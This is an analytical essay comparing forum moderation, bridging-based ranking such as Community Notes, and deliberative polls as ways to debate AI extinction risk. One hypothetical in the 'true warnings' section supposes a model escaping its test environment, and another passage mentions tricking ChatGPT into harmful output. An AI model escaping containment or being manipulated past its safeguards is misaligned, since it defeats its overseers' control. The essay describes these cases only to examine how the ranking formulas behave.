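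LessWrong's rules on AI writing became stricter. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) asked authors who used AI for writing help to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and to leave out anything they couldn't verify. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026) requires any text that a model wrote or substantially edited to go in a labelled block. Software that rejects posts for looking too much like unlabelled AI writing now checks posts by established members as well as newcomers. Authors may still use AI for research and light editing.

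The moderators object to claims phrased by a chatbot because they see a written claim as a kind of testimony. If someone asks an author why they are so confident that developers would notice a dangerous model, the author should have a belief to defend. An author who let a chatbot phrase the claim may discover that they never believed it. This is a good reason in a debate about AI risk, because two people can't find the premise they disagree on if one of them didn't choose the premises of their own argument.

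Some authors objected that the rule treats careful work the same as rubbish. One popular writer, who dictates drafts, has a model tidy them and then edits the result, feared that a label would make readers skip the post. The moderators replied that this writer's posts were fine and that the detector wouldn't have flagged any of them. But they wouldn't let authors decide whether they stood behind AI-written text, because even members with high karma had misjudged this too often.

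The EA Forum relies more on readers to decide how to treat AI-written posts. It first asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed trivial help, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it heavily. Since July 2026, it has used a detector to sort posts into four bands, from no label to almost entirely AI-written.

### Do members reason well, or just agree?

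High karma doesn't guarantee good reasoning. Before the EA Forum split its votes, a contributor sampled 20 high-karma posts at random and guessed that about 30% of such posts had significant problems in their reasoning (90% confidence interval: 10% to 50%). This is one person's judgement of a small sample that wasn't limited to AI. Without a similar sample of low-karma posts, it also can't show whether posts with high karma are better reasoned than those with low karma.

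The author suspected that a vote could mean almost anything, including "I agree", "this makes me feel good" and "this person is on my side". Both forums introduced separate votes to help with this, but only for comments, and the sample consisted of posts.

A larger study examined 884 LessWrong posts on AI risk and alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. The researchers wrote 32 example sentences about "abstract" risks, such as tiny robots dismantling the Earth to make paperclips, and 32 about "tangible" ones, such as someone tricking ChatGPT into producing harmful content. They then used software to classify each post by which set of sentences it resembled more.

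After ChatGPT came out, posts shifted clearly towards tangible risks, and they shifted a little further after GPT-4. Most contributors wrote about both kinds of risk, and the researchers concluded that the community had changed its focus as a whole rather than splitting into camps. That is some evidence against the view that the community is a sect that ignores the outside world. It doesn't show that members tolerate dissent, because people who write about the same risk may or may not agree about it. The study also had no comparison site, and people checked the software's classification on only 40 posts.

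A LessWrong moderator has described the site's debates about AI as "pretty tribal and bad on multiple sides". If that is right, members still disagree about AI, but the site's features haven't kept the disagreement calm.

### The ban of Said Achmiz

The best-documented dispute over moderators' power on LessWrong concerns Said Achmiz, a prolific commenter who persistently asked authors for definitions and examples. Achmiz had also built GreaterWrong, an alternative way to read the site. Habryka banned him for three years on August 22, 2025, after years of warnings and a three-month limit on his comments.

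Habryka accepted that Achmiz helped to stop LessWrong from becoming a place where everyone politely praises everyone else, but complained about the effort it took authors to respond. Habryka guessed that answering a critical comment well takes about five times as long as writing it, so a critic who only asks questions can exhaust almost any author, however good the post. The critic can also stop at any time, but an author who stops replying seems to have lost the argument. Habryka added that Achmiz's questions implied that authors had done something wrong, and that Achmiz would then deny implying it.

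Achmiz rejected this account. He argued that if an author can't give an example of a claim, there is a problem with the claim. He also argued that the moderators could have written clearer rules or let users hide comments from people they disliked.

*Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026), a rebuttal by someone who has written more than 100 LessWrong posts, argues that the ban contradicts the site's values, because a forum can only make people get their arguments right if commenters point out errors, including small ones, and criticism isn't a punishment. It also objects that Habryka discusses the effect of Achmiz's comments without asking whether they were correct. Authors who disliked Achmiz could already block him from their own posts, which would have left everyone else free to argue with him.

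This last point seems the strongest, though Habryka had an answer to it. A month before the ban, an author had blocked Achmiz, who then joined others in publicly calling that author a coward. If blocking a critic brings public scorn, many authors won't dare.

Each side fears that people will leave. In 2023, a moderator recalled complaints about Achmiz from seven members with more than 2,000 karma. One gave him as a reason for leaving, and three or four took part less because of behaviour like his. A commenter who opposed the ban called it "a critical step backwards" under the announcement and wrote that this disagreement with the moderators would be the last. Nobody has counted the people who left over the criticism or the ban, and those who never posted are even harder to count.

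The principle behind the ban matters for AI risk, though the ban wasn't about Achmiz's opinions on AI. An author who warns of an unprecedented catastrophe can't answer a demand for examples by citing past cases. Authors may stop writing about the subject if they must answer every such demand, but weak arguments that AI will cause extinction will survive more easily if moderators treat the demands as harassment.

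Members have little recourse if they think the moderators made a wrong decision. Habryka considered appointing independent judges but decided that good ones would be expensive and would care less than someone whose reputation depended on the site. He promised a pause before serious bans, a searchable record of past decisions and a chance for banned members to defend themselves. Members can also try to persuade Yudkowsky or the board of the organisation that runs LessWrong to replace Habryka, or they can go elsewhere.

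According to the rebuttal, the last option is hard to reconcile with the site's history. Habryka's team relaunched LessWrong in 2017 partly to bring a scattered community back to one place for discussion. The more the team succeeds, the more a member loses by being banned. Habryka is unusually open about his reasons, which lets members judge his decisions but gives them no power to reverse them.

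### The people who never take part

Most people will never post on either forum. The study of AI risk posts found 454 authors and 1,622 commenters over two years, on a site that gets about 1.7 million visits a month. The 558 people who answered LessWrong's 2023 survey had a median age of 29. About 89% were male at birth, half lived in the United States and more than half worked in computing. They chose to take part, so the survey figures are only a rough guide to the membership.

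LessWrong's moderators don't claim to represent the public. In a draft reply to people whose posts they reject, they explain that the site was built for a certain kind of discussion among people who accept certain basics. Universities also exclude most people, and their research can still be useful to everyone else. A few hundred well-informed people may be enough to find the flaw in an argument about how an AI system would behave.

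Members of selective forums are a poor sample for deciding how much danger is acceptable in return for AI's benefits. That depends on what people value and what they stand to lose, and a retired nurse may weigh a 5% chance of catastrophe very differently from a 29-year-old programmer. Screening applicants better wouldn't bring in the nurse's view, because she has no reason to apply.

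## The view that ranking should reward agreement across camps

LessWrong's entry rules wouldn't prompt a retired nurse to apply, but she may already use Facebook. Advocates of bridging-based ranking want to keep the large platforms and change how they rank posts. Today a post does well on X if it provokes many reactions. Under bridging-based ranking, it would do well if people who usually disagree with each other approved of it. Someone who wanted to be heard on AI risk would then have to write something the other side could accept.

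Most of the evidence comes from Community Notes, X's system for attaching corrections to misleading posts. Researchers have mainly observed the system or rerun its calculations on old ratings. The notes are short, factual and cover all kinds of subjects, so the evidence applies only loosely to long arguments about whether AI could cause extinction.

### The advocates' case

In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Ovadya (2022) argues that ranking matters most for its effect on what people produce. Attention brings money and power, so politicians and journalists learn to make whatever the feed rewards. Ovadya therefore thinks two popular reforms are inadequate. Chronological feeds reward whoever posts most. Middleware lets readers choose their feeds, but politicians can still gain followers by attacking opponents if enough readers choose feeds full of attacks.

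Ovadya and Luke Thorburn set out the idea more fully in *Bridging Systems*, which names advanced AI, climate change and pandemics as problems that people can't solve without cooperating. They want to build mutual understanding and trust so that people can disagree productively, not to make everyone agree. They also don't want to fill feeds with posts from the other side, since research suggests this can make division worse.

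Companies would need a reason to change how they rank posts. Ovadya suggests that a calmer platform would attract advertisers, cost less to moderate and perhaps keep its users longer, but admits that managers whose pay depends on short-term figures may not want to risk it. *Bridging Systems* also concedes that bridging would be easiest to maintain under a monopoly and might work less well on federated networks, so people who want to break up the platforms' power can't assume it would work as well under their plans.

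### How Community Notes works

Any X user who meets certain conditions can write a note or rate other people's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system then tries to predict every rating with one formula:

predicted rating = general mean + rater's term + note's term + (rater's position × note's position)

- The general mean reflects how favourable ratings are overall.
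- The rater's term is higher for people who tend to rate notes as helpful.
- The note's term reflects how helpful people find the note, apart from everything else in the formula.
- The positions are points on a line. The system learns them from the ratings alone, by placing people who rate notes alike close together. If a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product is positive and the predicted rating goes up.

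The software finds the values that bring the predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier for the terms (0.15) than for the positions (0.03). The system therefore tends to attribute one camp's strong approval of a note to the note's position rather than its helpfulness.

X repeats this calculation every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). To be shown, a note needs a term of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), several of whom work on Community Notes, give the same 0.40 threshold in *Gaming Consensus* and add that a note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the line. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the basic model counts a note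 with a term of −0.08 or lower as not helpful. Notes with terms between −0.08 and 0.40 wait for more ratings.

### Two notes on one post

Suppose someone posts, "Most AI researchers think AI will wipe out humanity." One user proposes a note citing the 2016 survey in which the median researcher put the chance of such an outcome at 5%. Another proposes a note that reads, "Doomers are paid to frighten you."

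A hundred people rate both notes. Ninety are accelerationists, whom the system has placed at −1, and ten are people who fear extinction, at +1. The general mean is 0.3 and every rater's term is zero. (All these ratings and positions are invented.)

| Note | Average rating from accelerationists | Average rating from the worried | Average of all 100 ratings | Note's position | Note's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
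| Survey | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.88 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Insult | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

The last two columns for the insult give the note's term and its position. Both are calculated from each camp's average minus the general mean, which is 0.7 for the accelerationists and −0.3 for the worried. The term is the midpoint of these two numbers, 0.2. The position is −0.5, which is half the distance between them, with a minus sign because the accelerationists are on the negative side.

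The insult wins on a simple average because nine in ten raters are accelerationists, but it loses under the bridging formula because a camp can't raise a note's term much just by having more raters.

The table leaves out X's penalties, which lower the terms to about 0.41 for the survey note and 0.18 for the insult, so the survey note only just qualifies. If half as many people had rated the survey note, in the same proportions, its term would be about 0.35 and X would not show it yet.

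### From notes to posts

A platform could use the same formula to rank ordinary posts, with likes in place of ratings. Facebook has tried something similar with comments. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas et al., 2024) reports that in 2021 Facebook began to favour comments that drew positive reactions from users with different social networks and habits. In Facebook's internal experiments, people saw less polarizing content and fewer bullying comments, and views of comments rose by 0.69%. These results are encouraging, though the figures are Facebook's own.

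A new post has no likes yet, so some researchers ask a language model to predict who would approve of it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative feeds, including one that used this method. This "Diverse Approval" feed replaced posts about political and social issues with others on such issues that a model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find "valuable, interesting, and engaging". Together, the five feeds reduced affective polarization very slightly.

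For AI risk, the model could predict the reactions of an average accelerationist and an average person who fears extinction. This would work from the first minute and need no data about users. But someone would have to choose the camps, and the model might rely on a caricature of each.

### Speed, coverage and accuracy

According to Laprevotte, X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, and they appear on average 26 hours after the post. By then, the post has usually had about 80% of its engagement. On a thread that spread as fast as Coxon's, a correction that late would have missed a large part of the audience. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm in 2025, publishes 6% of proposed notes. Outsiders can't easily find out why because Meta, unlike X, doesn't release data on contributors, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

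Many notes go unpublished only because too few people rate them. Laprevotte found about 530,000 unpublished notes that met every condition of the core model except the threshold of 0.40. A third of them would have reached it with more ratings like the ones they already had. Among those old enough for rating to have ended, 44% got no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

Laprevotte proposes that X publish a note once its ratings are at least as good, on eight measures, as those of several notes X has already published. When he tested this rule on past data, it added almost 36,000 notes. Raters whom X had sampled at random judged these notes about as helpful as the ones that only X's system had published. X has also introduced a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

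The notes that do appear seem fairly good. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. In other studies Laprevotte cites, notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45–62%. Notes had a limited effect on misinformation across the whole site, probably because so few posts get one in time. Vaccine claims are much easier to check than forecasts about AI.

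Since July 2025, people have been able to connect AI systems that write notes to Community Notes. Li, De and colleagues argue in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) that machines should help write notes while humans keep deciding which ones to show. The Community Notes account on X has announced that AI writers added 50% more helpful notes in English in one week, and that one of them had written over 1,000. But more notes won't help much if there aren't enough people to rate them.

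*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) sorted notes by keyword and found that X had published 21.7% of the 42,665 notes in the AI and technology group, compared with 10.85% of all notes. This is weak evidence of how notes on AI risk would fare. One of the keywords was "deepfake", so many of these notes probably just identify a fake picture. Notes that mentioned both AI and Congress went into the elections group, so the AI group leaves out many of the most political notes.

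### Does the line match the division over AI?

The formula can reward agreement only between camps it can tell apart. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the line on which X places raters with independent measures of ideology and found that it matches the left-right divide. Opinions on AI risk follow that divide only loosely.

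This could undo the result of the example. Suppose the line separates Democrats from Republicans, and each party has nine accelerationists for every worried person. Both parties then give the insult an average rating of 0.9. Its position is zero, its term is 0.6 before penalties, and X publishes it as a note supported by both sides. When disagreement about AI doesn't follow party lines, the system works like an ordinary majority vote.

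Andreou and Sirivianos show that X's single line misses a pattern in how people rate notes. They refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and gave every rater and note a position on a second line. The second line improved predictions of held-back ratings about a quarter as much as the first had, and a third added almost nothing. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions, though they had no direct measure of trust. This could matter for AI risk, where people disagree about whether to believe companies and official evaluators.

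They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of the notes that divided people least on the second line and 11.7% of those that divided people most. Adding a second line to the model wouldn't get the most divisive of these notes published under the current rule, because their terms were low in the two-line model too. But it would show that one group found them helpful, which a single line hides.

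Selvam and colleagues defend the single line by arguing that extra ones might pick up differences in humour or writing style, so a note could rank highly by pleasing people with different tastes in jokes. A better answer may be to fit a separate model to each subject. X already does this for some topics, as Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) describes. The method finds the largest division in the ratings it is given, so a model fitted only to notes about AI might well find the division over AI. But it would need many ratings from both camps and would still have to fit everyone onto one line, even though people who doubt that AGI is near may agree with accelerationists about extinction and with safety advocates about regulation.

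### True warnings from a minority

The formula measures approval, which a true statement may not get. Suppose an AI company posts that its new model can't leave its test environment, and an engineer adds a note with evidence that the model has already done so. People who fear extinction rate the note 1.0 on average. Accelerationists, who have seen many false alarms, rate it 0.1. With the same general mean as before, the note's term is 0.25, which is far below the threshold and close to the insult's 0.2. The formula treats a correct warning and a partisan insult alike if they divide people in the same way.

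If both camps dismiss the warning, it does even worse and may be classed as not helpful. This is a serious problem for AI risk, because people who were right about an unprecedented danger would probably be a minority at first. On many subjects, events soon show who was right and people can change their ratings, but if the danger is extinction, the proof would come too late for them to do so.

*Bridging Systems* quotes a broader objection from Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, that bridging could interfere with "important processes that may be necessary for a democracy". Some social changes began with conflict that most people disliked. Ovadya and Thorburn also accept that left and right can agree on something bad, such as prejudice against a minority.

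Supporters of bridging mainly reply that critics should compare it with the feeds people have now, which rank by engagement and don't select for true warnings either. A platform could also combine bridging with other qualities in its ranking formula, such as the accuracy of a source. *Bridging Systems* recognises that bridging may not be enough by itself where good information matters far more than mutual understanding.

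Andreou and Sirivianos mention another possible remedy, which is to give more weight to raters who have proved reliable than to those who agree with the majority. This could help with claims about what a model did last week, but it is much less useful for forecasts of extinction, because nobody has a track record on those.

Bridging does give people issuing warnings a reason to present evidence that their opponents can check. The engineer might win over some accelerationists by publishing the test logs. Even so, the objection seems strong enough to rule out cross-camp approval as the only test of what people should see about AI risk. It is weaker against a feed that also uses other criteria.

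### Organised campaigns and bland posts

Campaigns already try to influence the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a conspiracy channel on Telegram that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note correcting one of its claims. The note was rated helpful about three hours after the post but lost that status about a day later. The magazine found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and one other. Groups that pay people to post about AI might be tempted to recruit raters too.

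Selvam and colleagues found that coordinated accounts could also fake agreement between camps. X now looks for groups of accounts that rate in suspiciously similar ways, and checks whether a note still does well without ratings from the most active 0.1% of raters. It also asks a random sample of contributors for ratings and blocks a note if they rate it much lower than everyone else did. A campaign can't easily choose who is in the sample. But these checks need extra ratings, so they can delay good notes too.

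The last worry is that bridging will favor uncontroversial posts. *Bridging Systems* acknowledges that a bridging feed might mostly promote cat videos. Community Notes shows a milder version of the problem, since X published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud but only 6.7% of those about immigration. Nearly everyone dislikes scams, so a bridging feed would probably rank a warning about fraudsters who clone voices with AI above even a very good argument about extinction.

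Stray and colleagues kept cat videos from displacing political posts by replacing political posts only with other political posts. A platform could go further and compare posts about extinction only with each other. The most widely approved argument about extinction would then rank first among posts on that subject, no matter how many people preferred to read about scams.

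## The view that the public should deliberate in organised settings

A bridging feed can put a widely approved argument about extinction at the top, but readers can scroll past it and nobody has to reply. Advocates of organised deliberation would rather take a random sample of the public away from the feed for a day or more, give them balanced information, put them in mixed groups with a facilitator, and let them question experts who disagree with each other. A retired nurse, for example, might get a letter asking how much risk from AI she would accept.

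Unlike the research on feeds, much of the research on organised deliberation concerns AI itself, and some of it used control groups. But organisers have mostly asked participants about present harms and everyday uses of AI, so it is unclear how well deliberation would work for questions about extinction.

### The case for organised deliberation

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, began developing the "deliberative poll" in the late 1980s to improve on ordinary polls, according to Colorado Politics (2026), and ran the first one in Britain in 1994. If an ordinary pollster asks whether governments should halt the training of larger AI models, even people who have never thought about it will answer. Fishkin wants to find out what people would think if they could make up their minds under good conditions.

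Open platforms don't provide those conditions. On X, the information comes from whoever posts, and people mostly follow others on their own side. Moderators may remove insults, but nobody makes sure quiet people get to speak or that someone answers the best objection. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, moderated discussion among people with diverse views appears to reduce polarization even on highly contested issues, though the evidence comes from face-to-face events.

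Fishkin accepts that the method involves a trade-off. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, summarise what he calls a trilemma between equality, mass participation and careful thought. An election gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't require anyone to think carefully. An online forum can have many thoughtful members, but organised groups may dominate it. A deliberative poll gives a few hundred people an equal say and time to think, but leaves everyone else out.

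### How a deliberative poll works

Suppose organisers want to know what the public would think of a law that required a licence to train the most powerful AI models. They would proceed roughly like this:

1. They draw a random sample of the public and survey its opinions on the proposal.
2. They give participants a briefing with the main arguments for and against.
3. Participants discuss the proposal in small groups with a moderator, and each group chooses questions for the experts.
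4. Experts who disagree with each other answer the questions in front of everyone.
5. Participants take the same survey again. A control group takes both surveys without deliberating.

In a Norwegian poll on the government's use of AI, participants' average support for using it in parole decisions rose from 3.6 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale after deliberation. In the control group, it fell from 3.5 to 3.4. Subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change gives an estimated effect of about one point.

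The organisers of a deliberative poll measure each participant's opinion at the end and don't require the group to agree. A citizens' assembly usually meets for longer and writes joint recommendations. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* reports more than 150 deliberative polls in 50 countries.

### How Polis works

Polis is an open-source website that reduces deliberation to votes on short statements, which lets far more people take part, at any time. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes its use in Taiwan. Participants write statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software then positions participants by how similarly they vote and divides them into two to five groups.

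Polis ranks statements by how much support they have in every group. It first estimates the level of agreement in each group:

estimate = (number who agree + 1) ÷ (number who voted + 2)

It then multiplies the estimates together. The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from looking like unanimity. If only one member of a group has voted, and that member agreed, the estimate is two-thirds rather than 100%.

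Suppose 20 people who fear extinction and 80 accelerationists vote on two statements (the numbers are invented):

| Statement | Worried who agree | Accelerationists who agree | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Outsiders should test powerful models before release." | 18 of 20 | 56 of 80 | 74% | 0.86 × 0.70 = 0.60 |
| "Governments should leave AI companies alone." | 1 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 77% | 0.09 × 0.94 = 0.09 |

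The second statement would win a simple vote, but the first does far better on Polis, as it would on Community Notes, because both groups support it. Polis has an advantage over Community Notes for AI risk because it groups people by their votes on the subject itself, so the groups aren't tied to party lines.

Scores from different discussions aren't comparable, because each extra group lowers them. A statement with 80% agreement in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. True warnings that one group rejects also score badly.

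The larger problem with Polis is that participants vote on each other's conclusions without discussing the reasons. Polis can show that accelerationists reject a licensing law, but not whether they reject it because they doubt the danger or because they distrust the regulator. Taiwanese organisers have dealt with this by using Polis to choose the topics for a face-to-face discussion.

### Four events on AI

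| Event | Participants | Control group | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, June and September 2022 | 118 | 89 | Government use of AI in parole, refugee settlement and sick leave |
| Taiwan, December 2024 | 104 online, 44 in person, with some overlap | None | What Taiwan should consider when regulating AI |
| United States, October 2025 | 202 nationally, 52 from Colorado | 273 nationally, 67 from Colorado | Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms |
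| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 | None | AI and society in general |

The Norwegian poll described in *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) gives the clearest evidence that deliberation can change opinions about AI. Support for using AI in refugee settlement, sick leave and parole rose by similar amounts. Participants also felt they knew more about AI afterwards. They were better educated than the people in the original random sample who didn't take part (61% had higher education, against 36%), although weighting the results by age, gender and county made almost no difference. Both events took place before ChatGPT came out, when few people had firm opinions about AI.

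The Taiwanese event was the work of vTaiwan, a volunteer-run consultation process that began in 2014. Polis sorted the online voters into five groups, and the organisers took the five statements that divided them most to a workshop in Taipei. Attendees marked their opinion of each on a scale from −2 to 2, heard from people in different groups and voted again. Yang and Bachmann, who helped to design the workshop, found that the amount of change varied a good deal:

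- On whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, 53.1% of voters changed their answer, the most for any statement. The average slipped from −0.03 to −0.34, and the spread of answers shrank by a quarter.
- On whether governments should stop AI from reinforcing stereotypes, the average rose from −0.17 to 0.69.
- On whether developers must answer for harm caused by AI content, people moved slightly closer together.
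- On whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, 30% changed their answer, the fewest for any statement. The spread shrank by only 5%.

Yang and Bachmann take the last result as a sign of entrenched opinions. This seems plausible, since people have usually held their views on markets for much longer than their views on AI. But some people would probably answer differently if they took the same survey twice, and without a control group nobody can tell how many. The attendees had also chosen to attend, and they could see votes on a screen as they were cast, which may have moved some of them towards the majority.

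The American poll had the strongest design for testing whether deliberation matters, with a national sample, a Colorado sample and a control group for each. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists the poll's topics as work, healthcare, housing, consumer rights and the legal duties of companies that build or use predictive systems. The Colorado sample was small, however, and a percentage based on 52 people has a margin of error of up to about 14 points either way.

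EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly in Switzerland whose organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a survey, 177 were willing to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of these by weighted lot to match the population as closely as they could. Over two weekends, the 40 learned about AI, chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for human-made work and support for people who have to change careers.

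None of the four events was about extinction, and only the Swiss one clearly came near the subject. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than were worried about job losses (59%). In its closing message, the assembly called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on its power to make decisions by itself, but none of the five issues was about preventing a catastrophe. A random group of citizens can evidently produce sensible proposals about labels and jobs, but no one has tested whether it could weigh a disputed forecast of extinction.

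### A talk on extinction at Harvard

The closest thing to a before-and-after test on extinction comes from a public lecture at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He talked for 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions afterward.

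Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the answers of 89 people who took a survey both before and after. The question was how likely AI is to cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the size of the change depended on how much people already knew:

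| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates. The four groups started with similar estimates, but by the end those who knew least were the most worried.

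Kestin and Soares call the event two-sided, and Kestin raised objections, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learned from human writing. But an interviewer raising objections is a weak substitute for an opponent who believes them. Soares spoke first and answered each objection, and nobody spent 13 minutes explaining why extinction is unlikely. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Attendees' median estimate beforehand was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

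The shift doesn't show that Soares misled anyone, since a good argument should change the minds of people hearing it for the first time more than those of people who have heard it before. But a persuasive bad argument would produce the same pattern. Organisers could learn more by randomly assigning people to hear Soares, a sceptic such as LeCun, or both. If people who heard both ended up with views close to their original ones, the Harvard result would look like the effect of hearing mainly one side.

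### AI as a mediator

Facilitators are expensive, so researchers have tried to give some of their work to AI. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to Tessler and colleagues, who include its makers, each member of a small group first writes a paragraph of opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, perhaps 32, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statement. Members then criticise it, and the system writes a new version. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

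*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided afterwards. The machine gave minority opinions proportional weight in its first draft and somewhat more after members criticised that draft.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports the critic Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may work against deliberation. This seems a serious worry for debate about AI risk, because nearly everyone could endorse "AI companies should take safety seriously", but it would hide the premise on which they differ. Participants also write only to the machine, never to one another. Friess, Weinmann and Warné (2025), in *AI and Deliberation*, noticed a similar gap in older research. Of 171 articles they collected in 2022, 115 were about making discussions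 more rational, while few dealt with equality or with whether people answer each other.

Some newer systems let AI run the discussion as well. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) describes one that the government of Washington, D.C. used to learn how residents feel about technology. An AI agent prompts each person to reflect, the site shows the range of other people's opinions, and the agent asks follow-up questions. People still do the deliberating themselves, so they have to find time for it.

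### Agents that stand in for the public

Other researchers want AI agents to deliberate in people's place. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website, described in *Habermolt*, where an agent interviews its user, keeps notes and then joins discussions without the user. The user can correct anything the agent has written.

The agents sounded too much alike. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, their opinions averaged 0.745 when written from their notes and 0.649 when written after interviewing the user on the topic. The size of that gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own views are filling in for the user's.

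Research on simulated survey respondents gives another reason for caution. The Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) found that AI "digital twins" estimate public opinion poorly, especially that of Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents as stand-ins for people in deliberation about AI safety. Each of 746 Americans used three methods, in random order, to help divide a budget among four safety priorities: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and telling their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent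 and 6.1 for the single AI. People rated the first two about equally fair. None of the methods involved a discussion with other humans, so the experiment can't show that agents are nearly as good as a citizens' assembly.

Anthis and colleagues also ran almost 6,000 discussions between agents that represented invented people. Agents had more influence on the final budget if they were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less, but instructions to argue more analytically had no detectable effect. This is a bad sign for a method that is supposed to reward good reasons. In an earlier trial with open-ended questions, the agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. Real people who disagree about extinction don't agree that readily, and a process that skips their disagreement can't help them find the source of it.

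### Cost, framing, scale and influence

Low and colleagues repeat the usual complaint that assemblies are slow, expensive and open to only a few people at a time. Speed matters in debates about AI. For example, no organiser could have recruited a random sample before discussion of Coxon's thread ended. A permanent assembly could respond faster because it would already have members and staff when a new question came up. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends one for Britain. Online meetings with automated moderators also cut costs, though the best evidence for deliberation comes from in-person meetings.

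Framing is a harder problem, because organisers choose the question, the briefing and the experts. In November 2025, Stanford brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, in partnership with companies such as Meta and Microsoft. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* says that academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing for balance. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were open to riskier ones with safeguards, such as having to approve an action first. But the question was how companies should develop and deploy agents, and someone who wants development to stop would object to that question however balanced the briefing was. The Swiss assembly raises a similar concern, since an AI research centre organised it and one of the assembly's proposals was long-term funding for research, although the 40 citizens may well have wanted that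 anyway.

Organisers can reduce the problem by having rival camps write the briefing together and publishing it. They can also let participants choose the questions for the experts, as the Norwegian groups did by majority vote. Better still, they could give randomly assigned groups different briefings and see whether their conclusions differ. Organisers also need to pick questions that suit the public. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an EA Forum post, suggests asking what a society values and how much risk it will accept. The probability of extinction is less suitable, because Hinton and LeCun still disagree about it after years and 40 citizens can't resolve that in four days.

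Supporters can respond to concerns about scale by arguing that a few hundred randomly chosen people may represent the public better than the millions who post. This is a fair answer if the aim is to advise a government, but people who stay on X will go on arguing as before and may never hear of the assembly. Polis reaches more of them but doesn't let them discuss the issues with each other.

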